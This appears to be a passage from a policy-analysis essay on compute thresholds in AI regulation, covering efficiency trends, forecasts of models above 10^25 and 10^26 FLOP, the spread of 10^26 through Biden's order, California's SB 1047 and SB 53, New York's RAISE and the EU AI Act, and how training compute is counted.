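In the threefold case, L and U meet at about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A legislature that wrote this figure into law at the start would keep both regulators' support for the full ten months. If it instead chose the midpoint of the starting range on a logarithmic scale, about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would lose the small-business regulator's support after eight and a half months. Widening the starting range by a factor of ten adds only another ten months. For the agreement to last five years, U would have to start about 760,000 times as large as L.

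### How fast are the limits moving?

The fivefold growth in L comes from recent history. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, puts growth in the compute used to train frontier language models at a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the leading models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and treated anything larger as beyond the frontier. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A tenth of that is 5 × 10^25, so the small-business regulator would already reject the EU's threshold but still accept California's.

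Growth may have slowed since then. A 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training, using a smaller model. According to the article, GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

Fivefold growth also can't continue indefinitely. Developers have been training models for longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI notes that once they have most of the chips, their compute can't grow much faster than chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If L rose at that rate while U fell threefold a year, the range would last about 14 months.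 Even if the largest training run stopped growing, the fall in U alone would close the range in a little over two years.

The rate at which U falls is much harder to estimate because nobody knows the compute at which dangerous abilities appear. Researchers instead estimate how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for a given score on general tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, lists three lower estimates. In one, the compute requirement halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Another puts the yearly factor at about 3, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4.

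Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher central estimate of progress in methods, 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. They put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. To estimate how much capability comes from compute alone, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since Meta had used the same methods throughout each family. They attributed the improvement that compute couldn't explain to better methods. Much of the uncertainty comes from the Llama families, because the two older ones implied 4 or 5 times a year and the newest implied 20, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

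Anson Ho, the study's lead author, later raised his best guess to 10 times a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate includes the later stages of training, for which there is little public data. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute. That is close to what the safety regulator needs, because U is the least compute that can produce a dangerous model. But the method fits lines through very few models, and Ho warns that such lines can give absurd estimates, including one of 30,000 times a year.

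The table shows how long the tenfold range would last under these estimates if L rose fivefold a year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Range closes after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 12 months |
| 3 times | The illustration above | 10 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 7 months |
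| 50 times | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 5 months |
| 60 times | MIRI | 5 months |

The highest estimate of the rate is thirty times the lowest, but the closing time only falls from twelve months to five because it depends on the logarithm of the rate. The two regulators can therefore see that their agreement is short-lived without settling the argument about efficiency.

Efficiency gains may, however, depend on how much compute a developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which modern language models use. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. If most gains are like this, U should fall more slowly as it gets lower. This matters more for a very wide range than for a tenfold one. Ho notes that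 the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to leading models requires a large extrapolation.

### Purposes that keep the range open

Suppose the small-business regulator cared about a training run's cost instead of how the run compares with the largest one. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, included a cost test. L would then be the compute that a fixed sum can buy. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If training costs follow chip prices and U falls threefold a year, the range lasts about 18 months, which is longer than ten months but still short for a law.

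A different safety purpose could keep the range open indefinitely. A regulator might want an early look at the most advanced models, since nobody has seen what they can do, rather than try to catch every dangerous model. Her upper limit would be the largest training run, which would rise with L and always be ten times as large. Heim and Koessler interpret the EU's law roughly this way, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. If they are right, a safety regulator in Brussels and a defender of small firms have no built-in reason to disagree about the threshold.

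Regulators would still have to keep changing the threshold. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a fixed threshold that starts at the top of a tenfold acceptable range reaches the bottom in about 17 months. An agreement to revise the threshold could last even though no fixed threshold would.

Someone who wants to slow development is in a similar position when it comes to the number. The threshold has to be low enough to apply to the leading developers, but it can rise as they train larger models. The small-business regulator can accept such a threshold as long as it spares everyone else. The two are more likely to disagree about what happens to developers above it.

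A supporter who wants public information may have no lower limit, as long as someone has time to read the reports. She and the original safety regulator would both accept any threshold below U, so there would always be a threshold that suited both. As U fell, however, a fixed threshold would still become too high for the safety regulator.

U itself might also fall more slowly than the efficiency estimates suggest. Heim and Koessler argue that those estimates give only the fastest rate at which a threshold might need to fall. If companies get better at stopping cyberattacks, for example, a model that was dangerous last year may be less so now. Regulators could even raise the threshold if they learned that the models it covered were harmless. But efficiency gains also put more capable models within reach of start-ups and academics. Heim and Koessler think this may create a dilemma for regulators,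 who would have a reason to raise the threshold to spare these groups and a reason to lower it to keep watch on them.

### How many models will cross the line?

A regulator with limited staff to read reports needs to know how many models a threshold will cover. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this number in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started with the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

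They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. Kumar and Manning ran the forecast 1,000 times with different assumptions, including how much of each year's compute goes to the largest model. The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models above each threshold by the end of the year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

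| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The medians imply about 22 new models above the EU's threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028. An office that could just keep up in 2025 would have more than twice as many to deal with in 2028. A threshold that moved with the frontier would avoid this. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest one, with little change through 2028, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. This moving threshold is the small-business regulator's rule, and it would also suit an overworked office.

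When Kumar and Manning applied their method to the years 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. This is weaker support than it seems because they built the forecast with data from the same years. Their database includes only notable models, so their medians are probably too low. The number of models also differs from the number a law covers because, for example, some models are never released in the EU, and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

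### Is compute a good enough proxy?

The range model assumes that more compute means more danger, so a single U separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and danger is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a single U to do this. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which builds language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into advice for policymakers.

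Hooker points out that small models increasingly beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Carefully selected training data and better methods can substitute for size. She adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, and that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 as a threshold. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, already occur in models trained with far less compute than either threshold.

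The comparison of Aya with BLOOM is less damaging than it looks, because parameters aren't the same as compute. By the usual formula, an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as a 176-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22 times as much text. Many small models are small because their developers used their compute to train on more text. Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer. If nobody can predict which abilities appear at 10^26 FLOP, the safety regulator can't know U and has reason to lower her limit towards L as a precaution.

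Heim and Koessler think Hooker misjudges the role of compute. They see it as a first filter, where a crude proxy is tolerable because a regulator can drop the extra duties if a closer examination finds no cause for concern. They also see problems with the alternatives. Direct tests of capability are closer to what matters, but nobody can run them before a model exists, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. There is no agreed way to calculate "effective compute", which adjusts a model's FLOP for improvements in efficiency.

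Using the threshold as a filter answers complaints about over-inclusion well, because the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to do some paperwork and testing. It helps less with under-inclusion, because the filter doesn't flag dangerous models below the line for examination. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute may be dangerous, and suggest that other laws should deal with them.

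Events since 2024 have helped each side. Hooker complained that no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26 and that the EU's threshold of 10^25 would affect only a handful. By April 2025, however, Kumar and Manning could cite estimates of two public models above 10^26 and about thirty above 10^25. Heim and Koessler had expected improvements made after the main training run to be worth roughly a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, and thought they were unlikely to let a model overtake much larger ones.

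Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have made training compute a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5 by about as much as the frontier normally gains in a year, although OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5. A threshold used as a first filter only has to catch both models, and one set well below the frontier might still have done so.

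Whether this is good enough depends on the purpose. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls thresholds "fine" for the aim it attributes to Executive Order 14110, which was to get a few big companies to talk to the government. It questions whether they would work for rules that impose real costs on developers. Hooker wants governments to state which risks they are worried about, so that the public can judge whether a threshold is likely to reduce them. This would be awkward for supporters who agreed on the threshold by leaving the risks unspecified.

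### Distillation and compute spent in use

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities and needed about 3% of the training compute. If a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP to train and someone could distill it with the same savings, the copy would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the EU's threshold and the small-business regulator's L. DistilBERT was small by modern standards, so it shows that such savings are possible but not how well distillation works at the frontier. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so their figure of 6 times a year doesn't include this way of lowering U.

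A developer can also start with a finished model and adapt it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average. Many open-weight developers have far less compute than the developers of the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It is hard to tell how much of open-weight developers' progress comes from distillation and how much from talented staff or published research.

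Distillation is a serious problem for regulators who want a threshold to cover every dangerous model, but less so for those who want a warning, because the larger model has to exist before anyone can copy it. If that model is above the threshold and tests reveal a dangerous ability, officials learn what models trained with less compute may soon be able to do. They might have only a few months to act.

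Inference compute, the compute spent running a model, is harder to fit into a threshold. A user can have a model reason for longer, or generate many answers and pick the best, without adding to its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. That would cut U a hundredfold and immediately eliminate the two regulators' tenfold range.

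Ansari doesn't measure this exchange rate, and it can't hold everywhere. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that a model as capable as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because the gains level off until researchers find better ways to use it. Inference also costs money every time the model is used, whereas a developer pays for training once. A small group might therefore be able to afford an occasional dangerous answer from a model below the threshold, but not thousands of them.

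Adding inference to the total is difficult because the same model would be above the threshold for a user who runs a lot of inference and below it for one who doesn't. If someone else is running a downloaded copy, the developer may not know whether it is above the threshold. Ansari would keep training thresholds to pick out models for attention and add separate checks on how people use those models. This would suit the safety regulator. The small-business regulator would want to know who has to carry out the checks, since many of the companies that build products on other people's models are small.

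## Why have several laws adopted the same few numbers?

The two imaginary regulators could agree on a threshold for less than a year, but real thresholds have lasted longer. President Biden set one at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and California and New York have since written the same figure into law. The EU has kept its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

Laws may share a number because lawmakers in different places want the same thing from a threshold and reach similar conclusions about where to set it. Lawmakers may copy an earlier law to save work. Each side in a negotiation may have accepted the number in return for something else. Companies may also press for uniform rules so that they can satisfy several governments with one set of documents. Identical figures therefore don't show that people with different purposes have agreed on anything.

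The match could even be a coincidence, because lawmakers like powers of ten. A legislature that picked at random from 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 would match Biden's figure one time in three. The laws' wording and findings, and the amendments legislators made before passing them, are better evidence than the figures.

### A temporary federal number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had many purposes. Its opening section lists concerns about fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and national security. The order then sets out eight principles, including support for workers, civil rights, privacy and American leadership.

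The reporting duty for large models had a narrower basis. Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order defined the models of concern as those that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control by deception.

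The order also uses 10^26 in its rule about cloud companies' foreign customers, which Biden based on emergency powers against foreign hackers. One number therefore served two legal purposes, but a single president chose it for both and didn't have to persuade anyone else.

Biden meant the number to be temporary in both places. He told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date, and 10^26 applied only until the Secretary had defined them. The order gives no reason for using 10^26 rather than another figure. Hooker had raised this lack of justification as one of her complaints about compute thresholds in general.

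Critics attacked the order's legal basis more than its compute threshold. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that parts of the order went beyond the president's powers under the Defense Production Act, which earlier presidents had used for shortages and production crises. Someone could accept this objection and still want Congress to put the same threshold into law.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 by signing Executive Order 14148, though some accounts name a different order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains the text of 14148, which lists 14110 among its revocations, and a letter in which Trump told Congress the same thing. By then, California legislators had already borrowed 14110's compute threshold.

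### California copies it

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The 10^26 figure almost certainly came from Biden's order, because the two define a computing cluster in nearly the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a cluster as a group of machines that are "transitively connected" by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and can perform at least 10^20 operations per second. Biden's order uses the same unusual phrase and the same two numbers, but it also requires the machines to be in a single data centre.

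They seem to have borrowed the purpose as well. SB 1047 listed three main kinds of "critical harm": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks; and the same level of harm from an AI system committing crimes with little human oversight. These correspond closely to the three dangers in the federal definition. Wiener may have copied that definition or shared the fears of Biden's advisers, and probably did both.

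But the duties went far beyond the federal ones. Before training a model above the threshold, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Cluster operators would have had to check whether customers intended to train a model above the threshold.

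In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) described 10^26 operations as roughly ten times the compute used for any existing model. That made the threshold easier to accept, because it would have covered no model yet built. The committee also noticed that the bill's $100 million cost test could weaken the threshold. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million in the first year. If a dollar bought 49% more computing each year, as Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, $100 million would buy about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP two years later. Ignoring inflation, the bill would no longer have covered smaller runs, even though its 10^26 threshold hadn't changed.

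SB 1047 could also have involved a bargain, since it combined safety rules with plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but nothing in the bill or the committee's analysis shows that anyone traded support for one in return for the other. The bill's findings mention both severe risks and access to computing power for academics and start-ups, so someone with no particular fear of AI catastrophes could have supported it to get cheap computing. The sponsors included both the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. But the CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only if legislators later funded them, and Wiener presented the cluster and the safety rules as parts of one plan.

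### A governor who shared the purpose and rejected the rule

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, even though he shared its purpose. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he rejected the view that California should leave the matter to Washington. By contrast, supporters of the endangered-species law in Sunstein's example agreed on the rule while disagreeing about its purpose.

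He objected mainly to using cost and compute as the trigger. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also complained that it would apply stringent standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted a rule based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

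A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26, but its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither bill covers a small, specialised model from a small company. Because of the revenue test, most of SB 53 also doesn't apply to a start-up with little revenue that spends $150 million on a training run above the threshold, though all of SB 1047 would have.

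So Newsom's worry about small models can't explain why he accepted SB 53. Its lighter duties are a better explanation. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing risky models and no checks by cluster operators. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The remaining duties are mostly disclosure. A crude threshold does less damage when crossing it only requires disclosure, which is essentially Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a first filter. Limiting the duties in this way also partly answers Newsom's complaint about stringent standards.

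There are other possible reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom had recruited leaders in the field to advise the state. Their report appeared in June 2025, and SB 53 adopts key parts of it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The experts may have persuaded Newsom, or he may have wanted a law that the industry would tolerate. His veto message doesn't show which, though he praised California in it as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

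The bill's supporters had reason to compromise too. After the veto, Wiener complained that AI companies faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. He and two of the groups behind SB 1047, Economic Security California Action and Encode, returned with SB 53, which required much less. The Office of the Governor of California presented the new law as good for innovation, public safety and public trust in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The legislature emphasized catastrophic risk and transparency in its findings.

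People with overlapping purposes appear to have bargained over duties. Nobody seems to have reconsidered the threshold, even though its effect had changed. In June 2024, 10^26 was ten times more than any developer had used. By April 2025, according to Kumar and Manning, two public models were above it. Legislators who wanted to cover only the next generation of models would have had to raise the threshold. California's legislators may have wanted to cover the current leaders instead, for which 10^26 happened to be suitable, but more likely they kept a familiar figure.

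### New York moves towards California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December after substantial amendments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to June 2026, gives enough detail to follow most of the changes.

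| | Earlier RAISE | Final RAISE | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Financial test | Model cost of $100 million | Developer revenue of $500 million | Developer revenue of $500 million |
| Models distilled from larger ones | Included above $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Outside evaluation | Compulsory | Developer discloses whether it used one | Developer discloses whether it used one |
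| Release of high-risk models | Ban | No ban | No ban |
| Loss of control over AI | Not among the risks | Among the risks | Among the risks |
| Deaths needed for a catastrophe | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Deadline for urgent incidents | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline for other incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The compute threshold is the only feature that is the same in all three versions. Seven other features of RAISE changed to match SB 53. Four of these changes helped developers on the whole, and CSIS reports fierce opposition to mandatory outside evaluation. But the other three made RAISE stricter: they set a lower death count, added a category of risk and shortened a deadline. A company that only wanted a weaker law would have had no reason to ask for these three changes.

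A wish for uniform rules explains these changes better. A developer that already has to prepare for loss of control in California has little extra to do if New York requires the same, and it avoids working with two definitions. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which the first moderate law to pass became the benchmark and other states quickly moved towards it. Newsom encouraged this. When he signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

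A desire for uniformity doesn't explain all of New York's choices. The state kept its 72-hour deadline for ordinary incidents and dropped whistleblower protection, which SB 53 has. Dropping that protection looks more like a concession in New York's own negotiations. The two states also influenced each other, since Davis Wright Tremaine had described SB 53 as mirroring the bill that New York's legislature passed in June.

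There is little sign here that people with different purposes came to agree on 10^26. Both bills already contained the figure. The provisions around it changed, and the main purpose of preventing a catastrophe stayed the same.

### Later bills

States that adopt the common template don't always copy its lightest version. Illinois approved SB 315 in the first half of 2026. CSIS doesn't list the bill's exact threshold, but finds that state bills largely follow the figure in Biden's order. SB 315 also uses SB 53's 50-death standard and its deadlines for reporting incidents. Unlike California and New York, however, Illinois requires outside evaluation, a duty that the industry had managed to remove elsewhere, and evaluators can face penalties of their own.

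A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, has the same compute and revenue tests as California's SB 53 but hadn't passed by June 2026. Michigan's H.B. 4668 uses only spending thresholds. It would apply to a model that cost over $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS thinks the aim was to include cheap but capable models such as China's DeepSeek-R1. Michigan's drafters had a somewhat different purpose from California's and chose a different measure.

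South Korea may also use 10^26. Its AI Basic Act leaves the threshold for safety duties to a decree, and the draft that the government released in 2025 reportedly used that figure. Even if the final decree does too, we couldn't infer from the number alone whether Korean officials copied the Americans, had the same purpose or wanted to make compliance easy for global companies.

### Europe's lower number

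The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 operations. CSIS reports that Biden's order was a benchmark for the European negotiators, who were working on their own rules at about the same time. If so, they borrowed the idea of a compute threshold and changed the figure. The Californian committee estimated that the most advanced models in mid-2024 had used about 10^25 operations, so the European threshold would have been close to the frontier and the American one well above it.

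The EU also had a broader purpose. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its single market. Its first article combines regulating that market with supporting innovation and protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers therefore covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which none of the American bills cover.

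SB 1047 was stricter than the European law even though its threshold was ten times as high (10^26 rather than 10^25), because it imposed much heavier duties. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time, and that negotiators for the EU's member states were reluctant to impose any duties on frontier developers.

The choice of threshold affects who has to comply. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Kumar and Manning cited about thirty above 10^25 a year earlier, so these counts are rough. By CSIS's count, the thresholds in SB 53 and RAISE would cover models from only two companies, xAI and OpenAI.

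The table below compares the main laws. The purposes listed come from the laws' legal bases and findings where possible, and from CSIS's descriptions for New York and Illinois. New York's starting date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | Threshold | Cost or revenue test | Main duties | Stated purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
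| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, temporarily | None | Report training plans, security and test results | Safe and reliable AI for national defence, within a much longer list of aims | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, but officials can add smaller models | None | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Single market, innovation, health, safety and fundamental rights | In force |
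| SB 1047 | 10^26 | Model cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Avoiding the most severe risks; wider access to compute | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer revenue of $500 million for the main duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Addressing catastrophic risk; transparency | In force since January 2026 |
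| RAISE | 10^26 | Developer revenue of $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Safety, security and preventing malicious use | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Probably 10^26 | Uncertain | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, outside evaluation | Preventing catastrophic harm | Illinois approved it by June 2026 |

### Similar duties, different scope

The CSIS comparison covers six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine documents would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them.

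The laws differ much more about what to govern than about how to govern it, as CSIS has noted. SB 1047 would have applied to cloud companies and auditors as well as developers, while RAISE and SB 53 apply only to developers. All the American bills deal with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. Most have added loss of control. In the EU, a single death or a violation of fundamental rights can count as a serious incident.

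The nine documents aren't independent of each other, because some of the same people and companies helped shape them. Their similarities are therefore much weaker evidence of international agreement without a shared purpose than nine separate decisions would be. CSIS attributes the similarities to "coevolution" and doubts that other governments simply copied Brussels. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for another part of the code and a coauthor of California's expert report. Many of the same campaign groups, some with the same funders, were involved on both sides of the Atlantic, and the same few AI companies gave their views everywhere. The companies also already did many of the things that the laws require.

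In a larger study, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for official AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had one. They kept the strategies that were public and in English and counted updated versions separately, which gave them 74 documents. They listed the themes that recurred in the documents' goals, methods and principles. Then they reread each document and marked each theme as present or absent, keeping the passage that justified each decision.

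Almost all of the 74 strategies support national AI research (71) and the ethical use of AI (68). Most aim to build national capacity (61) and to become a leader in AI (59). Only 23 include human rights as a goal and 15 include national security, although some governments may keep their security plans in other documents. Fewer than 30 encourage public consultation, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence" and warn that some governments' ethical language may have little substance.

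Faveri and Bhasin mostly found what Sunstein would call agreement on an abstract principle, since almost any government can support ethical AI. Their study can't show whether governments accept the same compute threshold for different reasons, because compute wasn't one of its themes. They also didn't test why the strategies resemble each other. Their yearly totals are hard to read as a trend, since 18 of the strategies date from 2019 and only three from 2017.

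### Imitation, shared fears and agreement

Imitation best explains why 10^26 spread in the United States. California's drafters copied the figure along with the language around it, and they kept it in SB 53 after its relation to existing models had changed. Shared purpose also played a large part. The same three dangers appear in Biden's order and in all the American bills in the CSIS comparison, and people who fear the same catastrophes can agree on a threshold without an incompletely theorized agreement.

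Differences in purpose influenced the duties more than the numbers. Newsom accepted disclosure above 10^26 but rejected shutdown powers and a ban on risky releases. Campaigners who wanted those measures accepted disclosure as better than nothing. Europe and America agree more on duties than on numbers. European legislators want to protect fundamental rights and American ones mainly want to prevent mass casualties, yet both require developers to assess and reduce risks. This is the best evidence in the record of agreement despite different purposes, although much of the agreement may reflect the same advisers and the companies' existing habits.

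Copying a figure could be a way to avoid arguing about its purpose. A legislator who borrows one from the federal government doesn't have to explain why 10^26 is better than 10^25 or which harms it should prevent. That may well have helped SB 1047 pass the state Senate, by 32 votes to 1, but the bills and official analyses don't give it as a reason for copying the figure.

The federal government is the one place where people with clearly different priorities inherited an existing threshold, and they dropped it when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In 2026, his administration became more interested in overseeing advanced models after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the same tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 as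 in Biden's order. Concern about cyberattacks therefore brought back part of Biden's policy, but the new oversight of models is voluntary and doesn't include his compulsory reports.

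## What must be settled before training compute can be counted?

The legislators who copied the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's order could mostly avoid arguing about its purpose. That is harder for a company with a model near the threshold, because it has to decide which operations to count, and the sensible choice depends on the threshold's purpose.

Suppose a company called Alder uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. It uses another 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. The total is 10.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the threshold in California and New York, but without the synthetic data it would be 9.5 × 10^25, slightly below the threshold.

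Alder's model exceeds the EU's threshold under any counting method, since pre-training alone took 8 × 10^25 FLOP. But the EU has the most detailed counting rules, set out in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they don't bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. In May 2026, the July 2025 version was still the only one on the Commission's website.

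The American rules are much shorter. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archived copy of the Californian act, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the amended text of RAISE. Each act uses a single sentence to specify what to count, and the two sentences are nearly identical.

### Which operations belong in the total?

As a general rule, the Commission wants companies to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For Alder, that means compute used for pre-training, reinforcement learning and generating any synthetic data it keeps private. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best.

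Alder needn't count the compute used for safety tests, for training separate models that score its model's answers, or for the original training of a larger model that it distils. It can also leave out failed experiments that produced only lessons for its researchers. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt too, because a company may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text.

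Under SB 53 and RAISE, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Neither law mentions synthetic data. Alder could argue that writing text for a model to learn from isn't the same as training it. The state could reply that Alder used this computing power to train the model, and that the laws list what the total must include but not what it may leave out. Both readings are plausible, but Alder's model exceeds the threshold only under the state's.

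The table shows Alder's total under several counting rules. The last row includes only the reinforcement learning operations that adjust the model, estimated earlier at six in ten.

| What Alder counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| All three, with every synthetic sample | 10.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
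| All three, with only the tenth of the synthetic samples that Alder kept | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| All three, with only the reinforcement learning operations that adjust the model | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |

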